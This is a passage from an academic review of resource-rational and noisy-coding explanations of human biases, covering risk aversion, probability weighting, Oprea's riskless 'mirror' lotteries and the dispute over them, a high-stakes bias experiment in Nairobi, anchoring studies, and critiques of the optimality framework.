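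Dasgupta and colleagues also fitted the length of the search and the number of hidden objects to the data from this experiment and the next, and the best values were 230 steps and six objects. 230 steps seems like a lot, given that Vul and colleagues had argued that one sample is often enough. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that the search can return to the same hypothesis many times, so it considers far fewer than 230 different hypotheses.

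They say people stop early because thinking takes time and effort, but they don't calculate when a person should stop. Their experiment wouldn't have let them do so. Participants earned ten cents for each answer given within 20 seconds, whether or not it was accurate, so the payment can't be used to infer what another step of the search was worth to them.

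## Risk aversion and distorted probabilities as effects of imprecise coding

The standard catalog entry for risky choice is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It changes expected utility theory in two places. People value gains and losses relative to what they have now instead of valuing their total wealth, and they give each outcome a weight that differs from its probability. With the typical parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a gain or loss $x$ and the weight of a gain with probability $p$ are

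$$\text{value}(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}\qquad \text{weight}(p)=\frac{p^{0.61}}{\big(p^{0.61}+(1-p)^{0.61}\big)^{1/0.61}}$$

The second formula uses 0.69 instead of 0.61 for losses. The first formula implies that losing 100 dollars hurts as much as gaining 251 dollars pleases. The second gives a 1 percent chance of winning a weight of 5.5 percent and a 90 percent chance a weight of 71 percent. Together, the formulas reproduce the fourfold pattern, in which the same people may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

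The formulas describe choices but not their causes. Someone who turns down a favourable bet may dislike the risk or may misjudge what the bet is worth, and the same parameters fit both cases.

### Leaning towards the usual amount

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, derive similar behaviour from a limit on how precisely the mind represents numbers. The person in their model wants only to make as much money as possible on average, and so has no dislike of small risks.

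The idea comes from research on perception. People who glance at two clouds of dots find 10 and 20 about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 200, because accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. This would happen if the mind placed numbers on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere. Khaw and colleagues cite evidence that the same holds for written numbers when people make quick, approximate judgments. They don't claim that anyone confuses 20 dollars with 22, or that people can't do exact arithmetic if they try.

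Applied to a choice between a sure amount $C$ and a chance $p$ of winning $X$, the model works as follows:

1. Each amount produces a mental signal, which is its logarithm plus random noise with variance $v^2$.
2. The person also has a prior, because some amounts are more usual than others. The logarithms of the amounts she expects have variance $s^2$.
3. She combines the two in the best possible way. Her estimate of the logarithm gives the signal a weight of $k = s^2/(s^2+v^2)$ and the usual amount a weight of $1-k$.
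4. She takes the gamble if $p$ times her estimate of $X$ exceeds her estimate of $C$.

This is the same kind of correction as in the Bayesian sampler, where a person with only a few samples moves her probability estimate towards one half. Here it draws large amounts down and small amounts up, so the ratio between them seems smaller than it is. A true ratio of $X/C$ looks like $(X/C)^k$ on average, and she is indifferent when $p\,(X/C)^k = 1$, which gives

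$$\frac{X}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/k}$$

Suppose a person can take 10 dollars for certain or a 58 percent chance of a larger prize, and $k$ is 0.8, which means that the standard deviation of the noise is half that of the prior. If she saw the numbers exactly, she would want a prize of at least 17.24 dollars, which is 1.72 times the sure amount. With the noise, that ratio looks like 1.55, so the gamble seems to be worth only 0.90 times the sure amount. The prize has to reach 19.76 dollars before she accepts half of the time. She looks risk-averse although she values money linearly.

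The declining value of each additional dollar to a person, the usual explanation of risk aversion, can't explain so much caution about so little money. Someone with 50,000 dollars and a logarithmic utility function would want only about a tenth of a cent more than the fair prize. A utility function curved enough to explain why people refuse small bets would imply absurd caution about large ones. The noisy-coding model avoids this problem because the required premium is the same percentage at every scale.

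The noise also makes her choices inconsistent. If $s$ is 0.35 and $v$ is 0.175, she accepts the fair gamble 29 percent of the time and one with a prize of three times the sure amount 95 percent of the time. In a Boltzmann model with prospect theory's values, the modeller sets the randomness and the risk aversion separately, but in the imprecise-coding model both depend on $v$. People whose choices are more erratic should therefore also be more risk-averse, if their priors are alike.

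For losses, the same compression makes a large possible loss look less bad than it is. A person therefore chooses a 58 percent chance of losing $17.24 over a certain loss of $10. Loss aversion, which prospect theory represents with a factor of 2.25, is harder to explain this way. Khaw and colleagues can produce it by assuming that people have different priors for gains and losses, but they leave open whether the necessary priors are realistic.

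### Twenty students and a 58 percent chance

To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave each of 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices between a sure amount of money and a 58 percent chance of a larger amount. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prizes from one to four times the sure amount. The researchers used 58 percent and amounts that weren't round numbers to discourage exact calculation, and repeated each choice several times in random order to measure how consistent the students were.

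As the model predicts, the students' choices depended mostly on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. For 19 of the 20 students, a single curve based on this ratio did better overall than separate curves for each sure amount. It also did better than standard models that combine a curved utility function with random errors and have the same number of free parameters. At the highest sure amount, however, the students responded less to changes in the prize. In an earlier experiment by Holt and Laury with real gambles for hundreds of dollars, people became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. Khaw and colleagues accept that the declining value of each extra dollar may matter at that scale.

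Students whose choices were more erratic also tended to be more risk-averse, but both measures come from the same choices. A replication by Garcia and colleagues, which Khaw and colleagues describe, gives stronger evidence because it also measured precision in a separate task. Participants who compared clouds of dots less precisely made more erratic and more risk-averse choices between gambles.

However, the model's risk aversion depends on an assumption about the prior. To use fewer parameters, Khaw and colleagues assume that people expect prizes and sure amounts to be equally large on average. In the experiment, the prize was never smaller than the sure amount, and if all the ratios were equally common, it was typically twice as large. Suppose a student learned this and used a prior for prizes centred on twice the usual sure amount, with the same spread as before. For $k = 0.8$, she would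 then be indifferent at a ratio of 1.66, which is below the fair ratio of 1.72, so the same noise would make her slightly risk-seeking.

So noise alone doesn't determine whether people avoid risk or seek it. Khaw and colleagues' explanation works if people bring a prior from ordinary life to the experiment, or are slow to learn how its prizes differ from its sure amounts. If they adapt quickly, their apparent risk attitudes should change with the amounts they have recently seen.

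### Adapting to a range of payoffs

In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) tested whether efficient coding affects risky choices. Efficient coding is the principle from neuroscience that the brain represents the most common stimuli most precisely because its capacity is limited. For example, someone who walks from a dark room into bright light is briefly blinded because their visual system is still adapted to the dark.

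In Frydman and Jin's model, the capacity is a fixed number of neurons, each of which is either on or off. The chance that a neuron is on depends on the position of the payoff among those the person expects:

$$\theta(X)=\Big[\sin\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}F(X)\Big)\Big]^2$$

Here $F(X)$ is the share of expected payoffs below $X$. Suppose there are ten neurons and the person has to tell 18 dollars from 22. If she is used to payoffs spread evenly between 16 and 24 dollars, 18 dollars turns on 1.5 neurons on average and 22 dollars turns on 8.5, so she will hardly ever confuse them. If she is used to payoffs between 8 and 32 dollars, the averages are 3.7 and 6.3, and the signals often overlap.

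In the first experiment, 150 students at the University of Southern California chose between a sure amount and an even chance of a prize. Each student made 300 choices with a wide range of payoffs and 300 with a narrow one, in random order. The wide range had prizes of 8 to 32 dollars and sure amounts of 4 to 16, and the narrow range had prizes of 16 to 24 and sure amounts of 8 to 12. The first 30 choices in each condition let the students adapt. Among the remaining 270, the researchers hid 30 choices that were identical in both conditions.

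On these identical choices, the students responded more strongly to the amounts when they were used to the narrow range. An extra dollar in the sure amount was associated with an 18.6 percent increase in the probability of choosing it after the narrow range and a 13.7 percent increase after the wide range. The students also decided faster after the narrow range. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory with fixed parameters predicts a difference, because the offers were the same.

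This result shows that precision changes with experience, but it doesn't show a change in the average willingness to take risks. An extension of Khaw and colleagues' model explains why precision can change without changing that average. If the noise adapts so that $v$ remains a fixed fraction of $s$, $k$ stays the same when the range changes. The person's choices become more or less consistent, but she still wants 1.98 times the sure amount.

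In their second experiment, Frydman and Jin therefore kept the range constant and changed which payoffs were common. Participants took the gamble significantly more often when large payoffs were more common, again on identical choices. In Frydman and Jin's model, this happens because capacity shifts towards large payoffs, so people distinguish large prizes better and undervalue them less. The second experiment is better evidence than the first that an apparent risk attitude can depend on recent experience.

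After the first experiment, students did a task without gambles, in which they classified two-digit numbers as larger or smaller than a reference number. They were faster and more accurate with numbers they had recently seen often. The noise that Frydman and Jin estimated for each student in this task correlated with the noise in the gambling task, but only at 0.30. Frydman and Jin acknowledge that several other theories predict the stronger responses after a narrow range, including one in which people judge an amount by its rank among remembered amounts. The first experiment is therefore evidence against fixed valuations, but it does not identify the mechanism that replaces them.

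### Noise in the probabilities

So far, the person has known the probability of winning exactly. Khaw and colleagues also consider noise in how people represent probabilities. They apply the same correction to the logarithm of the odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the simplest case, the weight a person gives to a probability becomes

$$\text{weight}(p)=\frac{\alpha\,p^{k}}{(1-p)^{k}+\alpha\,p^{k}}$$

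Here $k$ is again the weight on the signal, and $\alpha$ depends on which probabilities she expects. This curve can come very close to prospect theory's. The third column below uses $k = 0.55$ and $\alpha = 0.73$, values chosen for this report to match the second column.

| Stated probability | Prospect theory's weight for gains | Weight from noisy coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
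| 50% | 42.1% | 42.2% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 90.1% |

Two free parameters can bend the curve into this shape, so the close match isn't evidence for noisy coding. But noisy coding gives the parameters a meaning. A value of 0.73 for $\alpha$ corresponds to a person who expects probabilities of around one third, and an experimenter can try to change that expectation. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (2023), Frydman and Jin develop and test a theory of this kind, in which the weights shift with the probabilities people expect.

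The formula also has the technical weakness of being exact only in the limit where the noise and the spread of the prior are both very small. A person with such a narrow prior would almost never expect a probability as low as 1 percent. Khaw and colleagues show that the general shape holds with more noise, provided the remaining uncertainty isn't too large.

Noisy coding also explains why people overweight rare outcomes, but its explanation differs from that of utility-weighted sampling, in which a rare outcome comes to mind too often because it is extreme. Under noisy coding, people give a 1 percent chance too much weight whether the prize is large or small. Both effects could occur in the same person.

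### The same arithmetic without the risk

If people misjudge gambles because they combine numbers imprecisely, they should make the same mistakes when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing 25 dollars each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is always 22.50 dollars.

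In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 corresponding mirrors. Each mirror had a correct value, its average, because anyone who values it at more or less than that loses money whatever their attitude to risk.

The mirrors produced the fourfold pattern anyway. Participants undervalued the mirror with 90 full boxes and overvalued the one with 10, as they did with the lotteries. Averaged across the tasks, the pattern was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was 80 percent as strong, although participants who made the usual cautious choices could not have lost money on a mirror. People who deviated more in one version tended to deviate more in the other (correlation 0.68). By Oprea's classification, 82 percent of participants showed the prospect-theory pattern in mirrors, and only 14 percent showed it in lotteries alone.

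Oprea concludes that these patterns are mostly mistakes that people make when something is difficult to value. He suggests that many people decide at the outset to value the option roughly to save effort. The multiplication itself doesn't seem to be the difficulty, since the results hardly changed when he described the options with 4 boxes instead of 100. In a further experiment with 113 university students and five times the pay, both patterns persisted, but the fourfold pattern was smaller overall. The fourfold pattern was 82 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 percent as strong. If better incentives remove more of the error from mirrors than from lotteries, part of what remains in the lotteries could be a real dislike of risk or loss.

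The results fit noisy coding, which applies equally to a 58 percent chance of a prize and to 58 percent of the prize for certain, but they also fit other theories, such as inattention. On the methods blog Data Colada, Oprea's critics complain that the paper doesn't explain how complexity would produce these particular errors. Oprea does list several candidate mechanisms, including noisy coding, but his experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

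### The dispute over who understood the mirrors

A simpler explanation is that participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries. The two versions looked almost identical, and someone who overlooked the payment rule would naturally give the same answer to both.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, argue that such confusion explains Oprea's result. In their re-analysis of his data, 75 percent of participants made at least one error on the questions that checked their understanding of the instructions. These participants' valuations were very noisy. They often priced an option below one that was worse in every respect, for instance by paying less for a 25 percent chance of 25 dollars than for a 10 percent chance of the same amount. They did this 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues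 attribute the similarity between mirrors and lotteries to this group.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result disappears only if one both drops everyone who made an error and looks at the median valuation. Among the 25 percent who made no errors, he still finds the pattern in the mean, and tests that don't assume a particular distribution support it. He considers the median a poor summary of these data.

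Both sides can be right about the numbers. In a hypothetical group of ten, if six people value the 22.50-dollar mirror correctly and the other four value it at 17.50, the median is 22.50 and the mean is 20.50. The typical person makes no mistake, but the mean still shows the pattern because the other four err in the same direction. Prospect theory is usually a claim about typical people, so the median matters more for the claim that most risk aversion is error. The mean is enough to show that some people make such errors even without risk.

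Dropping people who failed the questions doesn't establish the cause either. It removes those who mistook mirrors for lotteries, but probably also the least attentive people, who would make the most mistakes even on a complex task they understood. A better test would let participants see several mirrors pay out, or have them say before each valuation whether chance could affect their payment. If people still value the mirrors wrongly when they know that chance can't affect their payment, the cause can't be a misunderstanding of the payment rule.

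The dispute was still unresolved in 2026, and economists were still re-examining what such experiments can establish. Whatever the outcome, prospect theory could remain a good description of choices between gambles. If Oprea is right, the theory also describes some choices that involve no risk, and its parameters are a poor guide to what people want.

### A dislike of risk or a misreading of the numbers

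Anyone who infers values from choices has to decide whether apparent risk aversion is a preference or a mistake. Suppose a woman prefers 10 dollars for certain to a 58 percent chance of 18.50, which is worth 10.73 on average. If she dislikes risk, an adviser choosing for her should also take the sure amount. If she only misjudges the gamble, an adviser who copies her choice costs her an average of 73 cents each time. As with the smoker who wishes to quit, the adviser can't tell which is true from her choice alone.

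An experimenter could distinguish the two by reducing the noise while keeping the money and the odds the same. More time, training or a clearer display might reduce the noise. Suppose a subject starts with the values in the earlier example and will gamble only for a prize 1.98 times the sure amount. If the standard deviation of her noise then falls from half that of her prior to a tenth, her choices should become much more consistent and the ratio she requires should fall to 1.73, almost the fair one. If her choices become that consistent but she still requires 1.98, she has a preference for safety that imprecise coding can't explain. For many people, part of the caution may disappear and part remain.

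The comparison between mirrors and lotteries would be hard to interpret even if participants understood both. Oprea points to a study by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which people made more mistakes on problems that involved risk than on equivalent problems without it. A larger bias in lotteries than in mirrors could therefore come from the added difficulty of reasoning about risk as well as from a preference.

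Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that risk aversion comes only from misreading numbers. Oprea cites several studies in which telling people a gamble's average payoff had little effect on how they valued it. Someone who knows she wants as much money as possible on average should base her valuation on that number. Oprea replies that people may still struggle to connect the average to their own preferences. This is possible, but it is a different difficulty from the one in Khaw and colleagues' model, where the person knows her goal and is unsure only of the amounts.

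## Whether biases change with stakes, time and mental load

If a bias comes from saving time or effort, it should shrink when errors matter more and grow when thinking is harder, while a fixed bias should stay the same. Experimenters can test this without knowing how people think, by paying them for accuracy or by hurrying, tiring or distracting them.

Some of the derivations in the previous sections don't make this prediction.

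| Account | What limits thinking | If errors cost more | If time is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring as early stopping | Each adjustment takes time | More adjustment, if people know the direction | Less adjustment |
| One sample per decision | Each sample takes time | More samples, less probability matching | Fewer samples |
| Utility-weighted sampling | A fixed number of samples | No change | Usually more bias, if hurried people draw fewer samples |
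| Bayesian sampler | A number of samples that the modeller fits | No prediction without a theory of that number | Estimates closer to one half, if hurried people draw fewer samples |
| Imprecise coding | Noise in how the mind represents amounts | No change, unless effort reduces the noise | No change, unless hurry adds noise |

Lieder and Griffiths confirm the contrast between the first and third rows in a reply to critics. The anchoring model trades accuracy against time, while utility-weighted sampling optimizes the use of a strictly limited number of samples. Frydman and Jin's version of imprecise coding also has a hard limit, because a larger bonus doesn't increase the number of neurons a person has. A bias that doesn't change with the stakes is therefore evidence against some of these accounts but not others.

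### A month's income for a right answer

Economists have often dismissed laboratory biases, arguing that participants had little to lose. Richard Thaler summed up their view in 1986 as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this view with 1,236 university students in Nairobi.

Every student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions about a different bias. For a correct answer to one of the second pair, chosen at random, some sessions offered 130 shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000 (about $130). The median student had an income of 12,000 shillings a month. The questions covered four biases:

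- **Base-rate neglect.** One percent of screened women have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but people usually answer much higher. An easier version gave counts of women and a diagram.
- **The Wason selection task.** Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and students had to pick the cards that could disprove the rule that even numbers have green backs. The answer is the 8 and the brown card. An easier version asked whom to check in a bar with a minimum drinking age.
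- **The Cognitive Reflection Test.** A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people think of 10 first.
- **Anchoring.** Students derived an anchor of about 20 or 80 from their telephone number and year of birth, then estimated quantities such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

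The large bonus made students think 39 percent longer on average, but it hardly improved their answers. The last column gives the largest improvement within the 95 percent confidence interval.

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
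| Base rates, percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Card task, numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Card task, bar | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. On the anchoring questions, students took 24 percent longer with the large bonus, but an anchor 10 units higher still raised their estimates by 5.1 units, compared with 4.9 with the small bonus. Most participants had noticed the bonus, since two thirds later recalled its exact size. Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to be about 25 percent better with the large bonus than with the small one.

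These results also fit poorly with a Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$, in which multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 100. The model predicts that someone who cares only about the bonus and is right 59 percent of the time for 130 shillings will practically never be wrong for 13,000. In the bar task, people were right only about 62 percent of the time at the higher stake. A reward learner that assumes people get important decisions right would mistake some of their errors for preferences.

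### How much longer the students should have thought

The toy case from the section on anchoring gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. The best number of steps was 16 when each step deducted 0.6 points. If errors are penalized 100 times as heavily, the best number rises to 59 and the bias almost disappears. A student following this policy would spend nearly four times as long adjusting.

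The comparison is a little unfair, because the recorded times include reading the question. Students probably also wanted to be right for reasons other than money, since they took about as long with no bonus as with the small one. If a right answer was already worth ten times the small bonus to them, the large bonus made it only ten times as valuable. The best number of steps is then 38, still more than twice as many as before.

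The other tasks support the same conclusion. Enke and colleagues found that each additional minute spent on a question was associated with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of answering it correctly. Since only one of the two questions counted, one percentage point was worth 65 shillings in the sessions with the large bonus. If a student's monthly income pays for 160 hours of work, a minute of their time is worth 1.25 shillings. If the extra minute caused the improvement, students stopped when another minute would still have earned them about 50 times what their time was worth. Nobody used all of the 100 minutes allowed for the whole experiment.

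The extra minute may not have caused the improvement, because more able students may also have been more patient. Concentrating can also be unpleasant, so students may mind a minute of it more than a minute of ordinary time. Enke and colleagues suggest that students may have found the effort too demanding, been overconfident or believed that more effort wouldn't help, but say they can't separate these explanations. Overconfidence seems likely to matter, since students rated their confidence in the card tasks at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 14 percent of answers to the version with numbers and colours were correct. Someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to keep thinking, but then overconfidence explains the error, and we still need to explain the overconfidence.

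Enke and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their study directly tests and rejects the anchoring model of Lieder and colleagues. In that model, payment has little effect when the experimenter supplies the anchor and people know little about the quantity, as was probably the case when these students estimated the distance to Jupiter. But this defence means that the usual anchoring questions can't test the model's main prediction. The estimate of payment's effect is also imprecise, and given its standard error, the anchor's influence could have fallen by more than a quarter. In the bus timetable experiment, people did adjust further from supplied anchors when errors were penalised more heavily.

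### When people lack the right method

Enke and colleagues suggest that the students mostly lacked "the right way of looking at the problem." A student who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check by adding, since the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120. A student who doesn't know how to combine the percentages has no similar way to check an answer about the cancer test. This would explain why the bonus helped with the ball question but not with the cancer test.

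The reply fits the formal theory, which only compares heuristics that a given brain can execute. If a student can't combine percentages correctly, no bonus can make that an option, and the best available answer may be the same at every level of pay.

However, this reply means that the students get the cancer question wrong because they can't solve it, rather than because accuracy isn't worth the effort. The theory doesn't explain that inability, because it takes what people can do as given. The reply is also circular if the only evidence that the students can't solve the question is that they failed despite the money, since a modeller could say the same about any bias that doesn't respond to incentives.

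Researchers could test the reply by teaching half of the students to imagine 1,000 women and count those who would test positive with and without cancer. If the missing method was the obstacle, a large bonus should help only the trained students. If the trained students still ignored the stakes, that would count against the cost-benefit account of this bias. The version with counts and a diagram came close to such a test. The bonus had a more favourable effect there than in the version with percentages, but the improvement of 7.5 points could easily be chance.

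Students spent more than two extra minutes on the question with percentages, which was reasonable even if thinking was no use. They couldn't know this beforehand, and even a small chance of an insight was worth two minutes when the prize was a month's income.

### Tiredness, hurry and better information

The evidence for the prediction about the effort of thinking isn't much stronger. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) telephoned 104 students and university staff, half between 2:30 and 4:00 in the afternoon and half between 2:30 and 4:00 at night. Everyone then went straight to an online questionnaire with 12 anchoring tasks. The people woken at night felt much sleepier than the others (5.3 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and said they had made less effort (3.7 against 4.3).

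Participants in the study by Frech and colleagues didn't anchor more strongly, either on numbers they were given or on starting points they came up with themselves, such as when estimating the freezing point of vodka. For the self-generated starting points, the data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by factors of 2.4 to 4.8, depending on the question, which is moderate evidence at best. The study measured effort only by asking people about it, and the difference in reported effort was small enough that the number of adjustments people made may hardly have changed.

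Other results on mental load and time pressure conflict. Memorising eight letters made people adjust less from anchors they had generated themselves, but Röseler and colleagues found that time limits did not increase anchoring. They preregistered their study, as did Frech and colleagues, which left less freedom to choose an analysis that produced an effect.

*The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR-Based Task* (Wu, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) looked at information instead of effort. In virtual reality, 45 people stood on a platform 6 to 16 metres high. They said whether they were higher or lower than an anchor, a figure 4 metres above or below the true height, then estimated the height. Some scenes had houses and trees below, and others little more than distant city walls. The fuller scenes made the estimates more accurate but did not reduce anchoring. In those scenes, estimates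 were 1.21 metres higher after high anchors than after low ones. The difference in the bare scenes was 0.25 metres, which wasn't statistically significant.

The early-stopping account predicts the opposite, because someone who can see more should find values near a wrong anchor less plausible and move away from them faster. The result would also be the opposite if people treated the anchor as a hint, because a hint should matter more to someone who can see less. Estimates in the bare scenes were noisy, particularly at 16 metres, so the difference between the scenes may be less reliable than the anchoring itself.

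In a second experiment, 127 people saw only the full scene, half in virtual reality and half on an ordinary screen. Anchoring was similar in both groups. Participants also estimated some heights without an anchor, so Wu and colleagues could model each anchored estimate as a mixture of the anchor and the person's own estimate. In virtual reality, the best fit gave the anchor a weight of 19 percent. They also calculated the weight from how much less the anchored estimates varied than the unanchored ones, and got about 10 percent. This model describes the bias but doesn't show whether time or effort affects it. To find out, an experimenter could charge people for each second they spend on the platform and see whether the weight on the anchor grows.

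### How close people come to a computed optimum

Researchers can also calculate the best strategy for a task and compare it with what people do. In the planning tasks that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people could reach 86 percent of the best trade-off while following the best strategy only 55 percent of the time, because different strategies can be almost equally good.

Knowing that people are roughly resource-rational would do little to help a reward learner decide how far to correct their estimates. In the toy case with 0.6 points per step, someone who takes 9 steps and someone who takes 25 both come within about 13 percent of the lowest possible cost, but the first person keeps 11.6 units of bias and the second only 2.2.

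People think too long about simple perceptual decisions, while the Nairobi students seem to have thought too little. Perhaps people put their usual amount of effort into a question and change that amount too little when the stakes are unusual, so they overthink trivial questions and underthink important ones. The anchoring model already works somewhat like this, since it sets the number of adjustments to suit the average problem.

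Lieder and Griffiths expect people to think too much in some cases and too little in others, because people also need a rough rule for deciding how long to think. That is reasonable, but their account needs to predict when each error will occur.

### Whether any behaviour could count as optimal

Several commentaries printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article argue that the framework has too much freedom. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus write that in the limit the claim of optimality is meaningless, because "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is." They point to people who die taking selfies and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, where a little more thought would have been worth almost any effort. They also ask why people recognise hundreds of faces from school after decades but can't remember a ten-digit passport number. People can overcome such limits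 by training with memory tricks, so the limits can't simply follow from having a brain made of neurons.

Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell object to a different freedom: the modeller decides what problem the mind is solving, even though people can represent the same situation in many ways. If people then behave differently from the model, the modeller can say that they misapplied a strategy that evolved for another environment. Szollosi and Newell argue that this lets the model explain almost anything.

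Cvetomir Dimov thinks the bottleneck is measuring mental limits. Every experiment involves perception, memory and movement at once, which makes it hard to isolate the demands of one operation. He thinks many successful applications avoid this difficulty by hardly using mental limits.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use optimality to generate hypotheses, not as a claim about the mind. They agree with another commentator, Dobromir Rahnev, that the method's successes can't prove that people are resource-rational, but say this was never the aim. A few deaths from foolish choices don't disprove it either, they argue, because a strategy can be best on average and still fail badly in some situations. People may find passport numbers hard to remember because human memory suits the environments in which it evolved, where faces mattered and long numbers did not. Lieder and Griffiths also deny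 that modellers can assume whatever they like, because their method requires modellers to give evidence for any limit they assume, or to test it.

The first part of the reply is fair, but it is a large concession. If optimality is only a method, it is no reason to believe that a particular bias is the best a person could do. Each model then has to be judged by its own predictions, like any other model in psychology.

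The appeal to average performance is harder to accept without measurements of the situations people usually face. People rarely get the chance to earn a month's income in an hour, so one could excuse the Nairobi results as a failure in an unfamiliar setting. By the same reasoning, good fits in other laboratory tasks should count for less, because betting on strangers' gambles and guessing about Attila the Hun are unfamiliar too.

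The requirement to test the assumed limits is right, but the models in the previous sections often don't meet it. Lieder and Griffiths point out that ordinary rational models let the modeller vary what people believe beforehand, what they observe and what they want. Resource-rational models also let the modeller vary which mental operations are available and the resources each one uses. Lieder and Griffiths present this as an advantage for explaining differences between people, such as between children and adults. But unless researchers measure the operations and their resource use independently, these additions also give them two more ways to make a model fit. Lieder and Griffiths concede that researchers may be leaving unsuccessful analyses unpublished, though the pair have seen no evidence of it.

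### What a fair test needs

In the toy case, any number of thinking steps is optimal under some penalty per step, so a single level of bias can never contradict the model. With an anchor 30 units away, taking 9 steps is optimal if the penalty is 1.2 points per step. For 16 steps the penalty is 0.6, and for 25 steps it is about 0.23.

One remedy is for researchers to time a single recollection or comparison in a separate task, and to find out how much they have to pay people to spend another minute on similar questions. Dimov recommends taking such values from a cognitive architecture, a single model of the whole mind that has to fit many tasks. ACT-R, the most developed of these, covers hundreds of tasks, so a modeller who used its timings couldn't adjust them to suit one bias. Lieder and Griffiths welcome this proposal but think that the mind may have limits that no existing architecture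 includes.

The other remedy is to fit the model in some conditions and predict the rest. In the toy case, the best number of steps is 22 at a price of 0.3 points, 16 at 0.6 and 9 at 1.2. Apart from rounding, each doubling of the price removes about 6.6 steps, whatever the starting price. A researcher who doesn't know how quickly people's estimates improve could work it out from the first two conditions and then predict the third. If the effort of thinking also deters people, apart from the price the experimenter charges, the researcher needs one more condition to estimate how strongly.

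This test is strict because it checks the size of the change. Almost any theory predicts that people try harder when they have more to gain, including theories in which people don't optimise. The bus timetable experiment had only two levels of each cost, so it couldn't test the size of the next change. The Nairobi bonus was large enough to reveal a weak response, but there was no fitted model to predict how strong the response should have been. A better experiment would combine the two, with several levels of time cost and error cost, on a task where participants have already shown that they know the right method.

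## Whether the separate accounts add up to one model of a person

Even if each of the four derivations survived a fair test, each would cover only some of the situations in which a reward learner needs to predict a person's behaviour. The same woman estimates too high after seeing a large number, buys insurance, misjudges the chance of ice and turns down a favourable bet, and the learner needs to predict all of these.

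| Account | Limited resource | Mental operation | What the mind optimises | Main free parameters | Effect of more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring as early stopping | Time for each adjustment | Small moves away from an anchor | How many moves to make | Step size, price of time | The anchor's pull fades |
| Utility-weighted sampling | Number of imagined outcomes | Imagining outcomes, with extreme ones favoured | Which outcomes to imagine | Number of samples, noise in values, share of random choices | Less biased estimates, if the person imagines more outcomes |
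| Bayesian sampler | Number of recalled or imagined cases | Counting cases and correcting the count with a prior | How far to correct the count | Samples for simple events, samples for conjunctions, strength of the prior | Estimates move away from one half, if the person counts more cases |
| Imprecise coding | Precision of mental amounts | Combining a noisy signal with the usual amount | How far to trust the signal | Noise, spread and centre of the prior | None, unless time reduces the noise |

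All four accounts assume that the mind makes good use of limited resources, but they apply this assumption to different decisions. The anchoring model derives how long to think, utility-weighted sampling derives what to think about, and the other two derive how to interpret a signal or a few samples.

The four accounts could describe stages of one process, in which a person reads the amounts imprecisely, imagines some outcomes and then corrects for having imagined so few. But researchers fitted each model as if it were the whole explanation, which is a problem when two of them explain the same fact.

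### Competing explanations for the weight of rare outcomes

The woman with a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars has an expected loss of 10 dollars, but if she estimates it from five utility-weighted samples, her estimate averages 44 dollars. If she instead codes the probability imprecisely and treats 1 percent as 5.5 percent, her estimate is 55 dollars. If she does both, it averages about 100 dollars. A modeller who combines two explanations that each account for the full bias therefore predicts far too much bias and has to refit both. Combining entries in a bias catalog causes the same problem, even when each entry is derived from a principle.

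*Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* describes another candidate, decision field theory, in which people's attention moves between outcomes in proportion to their probability. A later variant adds distraction, so that people sometimes attend to all outcomes equally. If the woman is distracted 10 percent of the time, she gives the loss 5.9 percent of her attention, close to the figure from imprecise coding.

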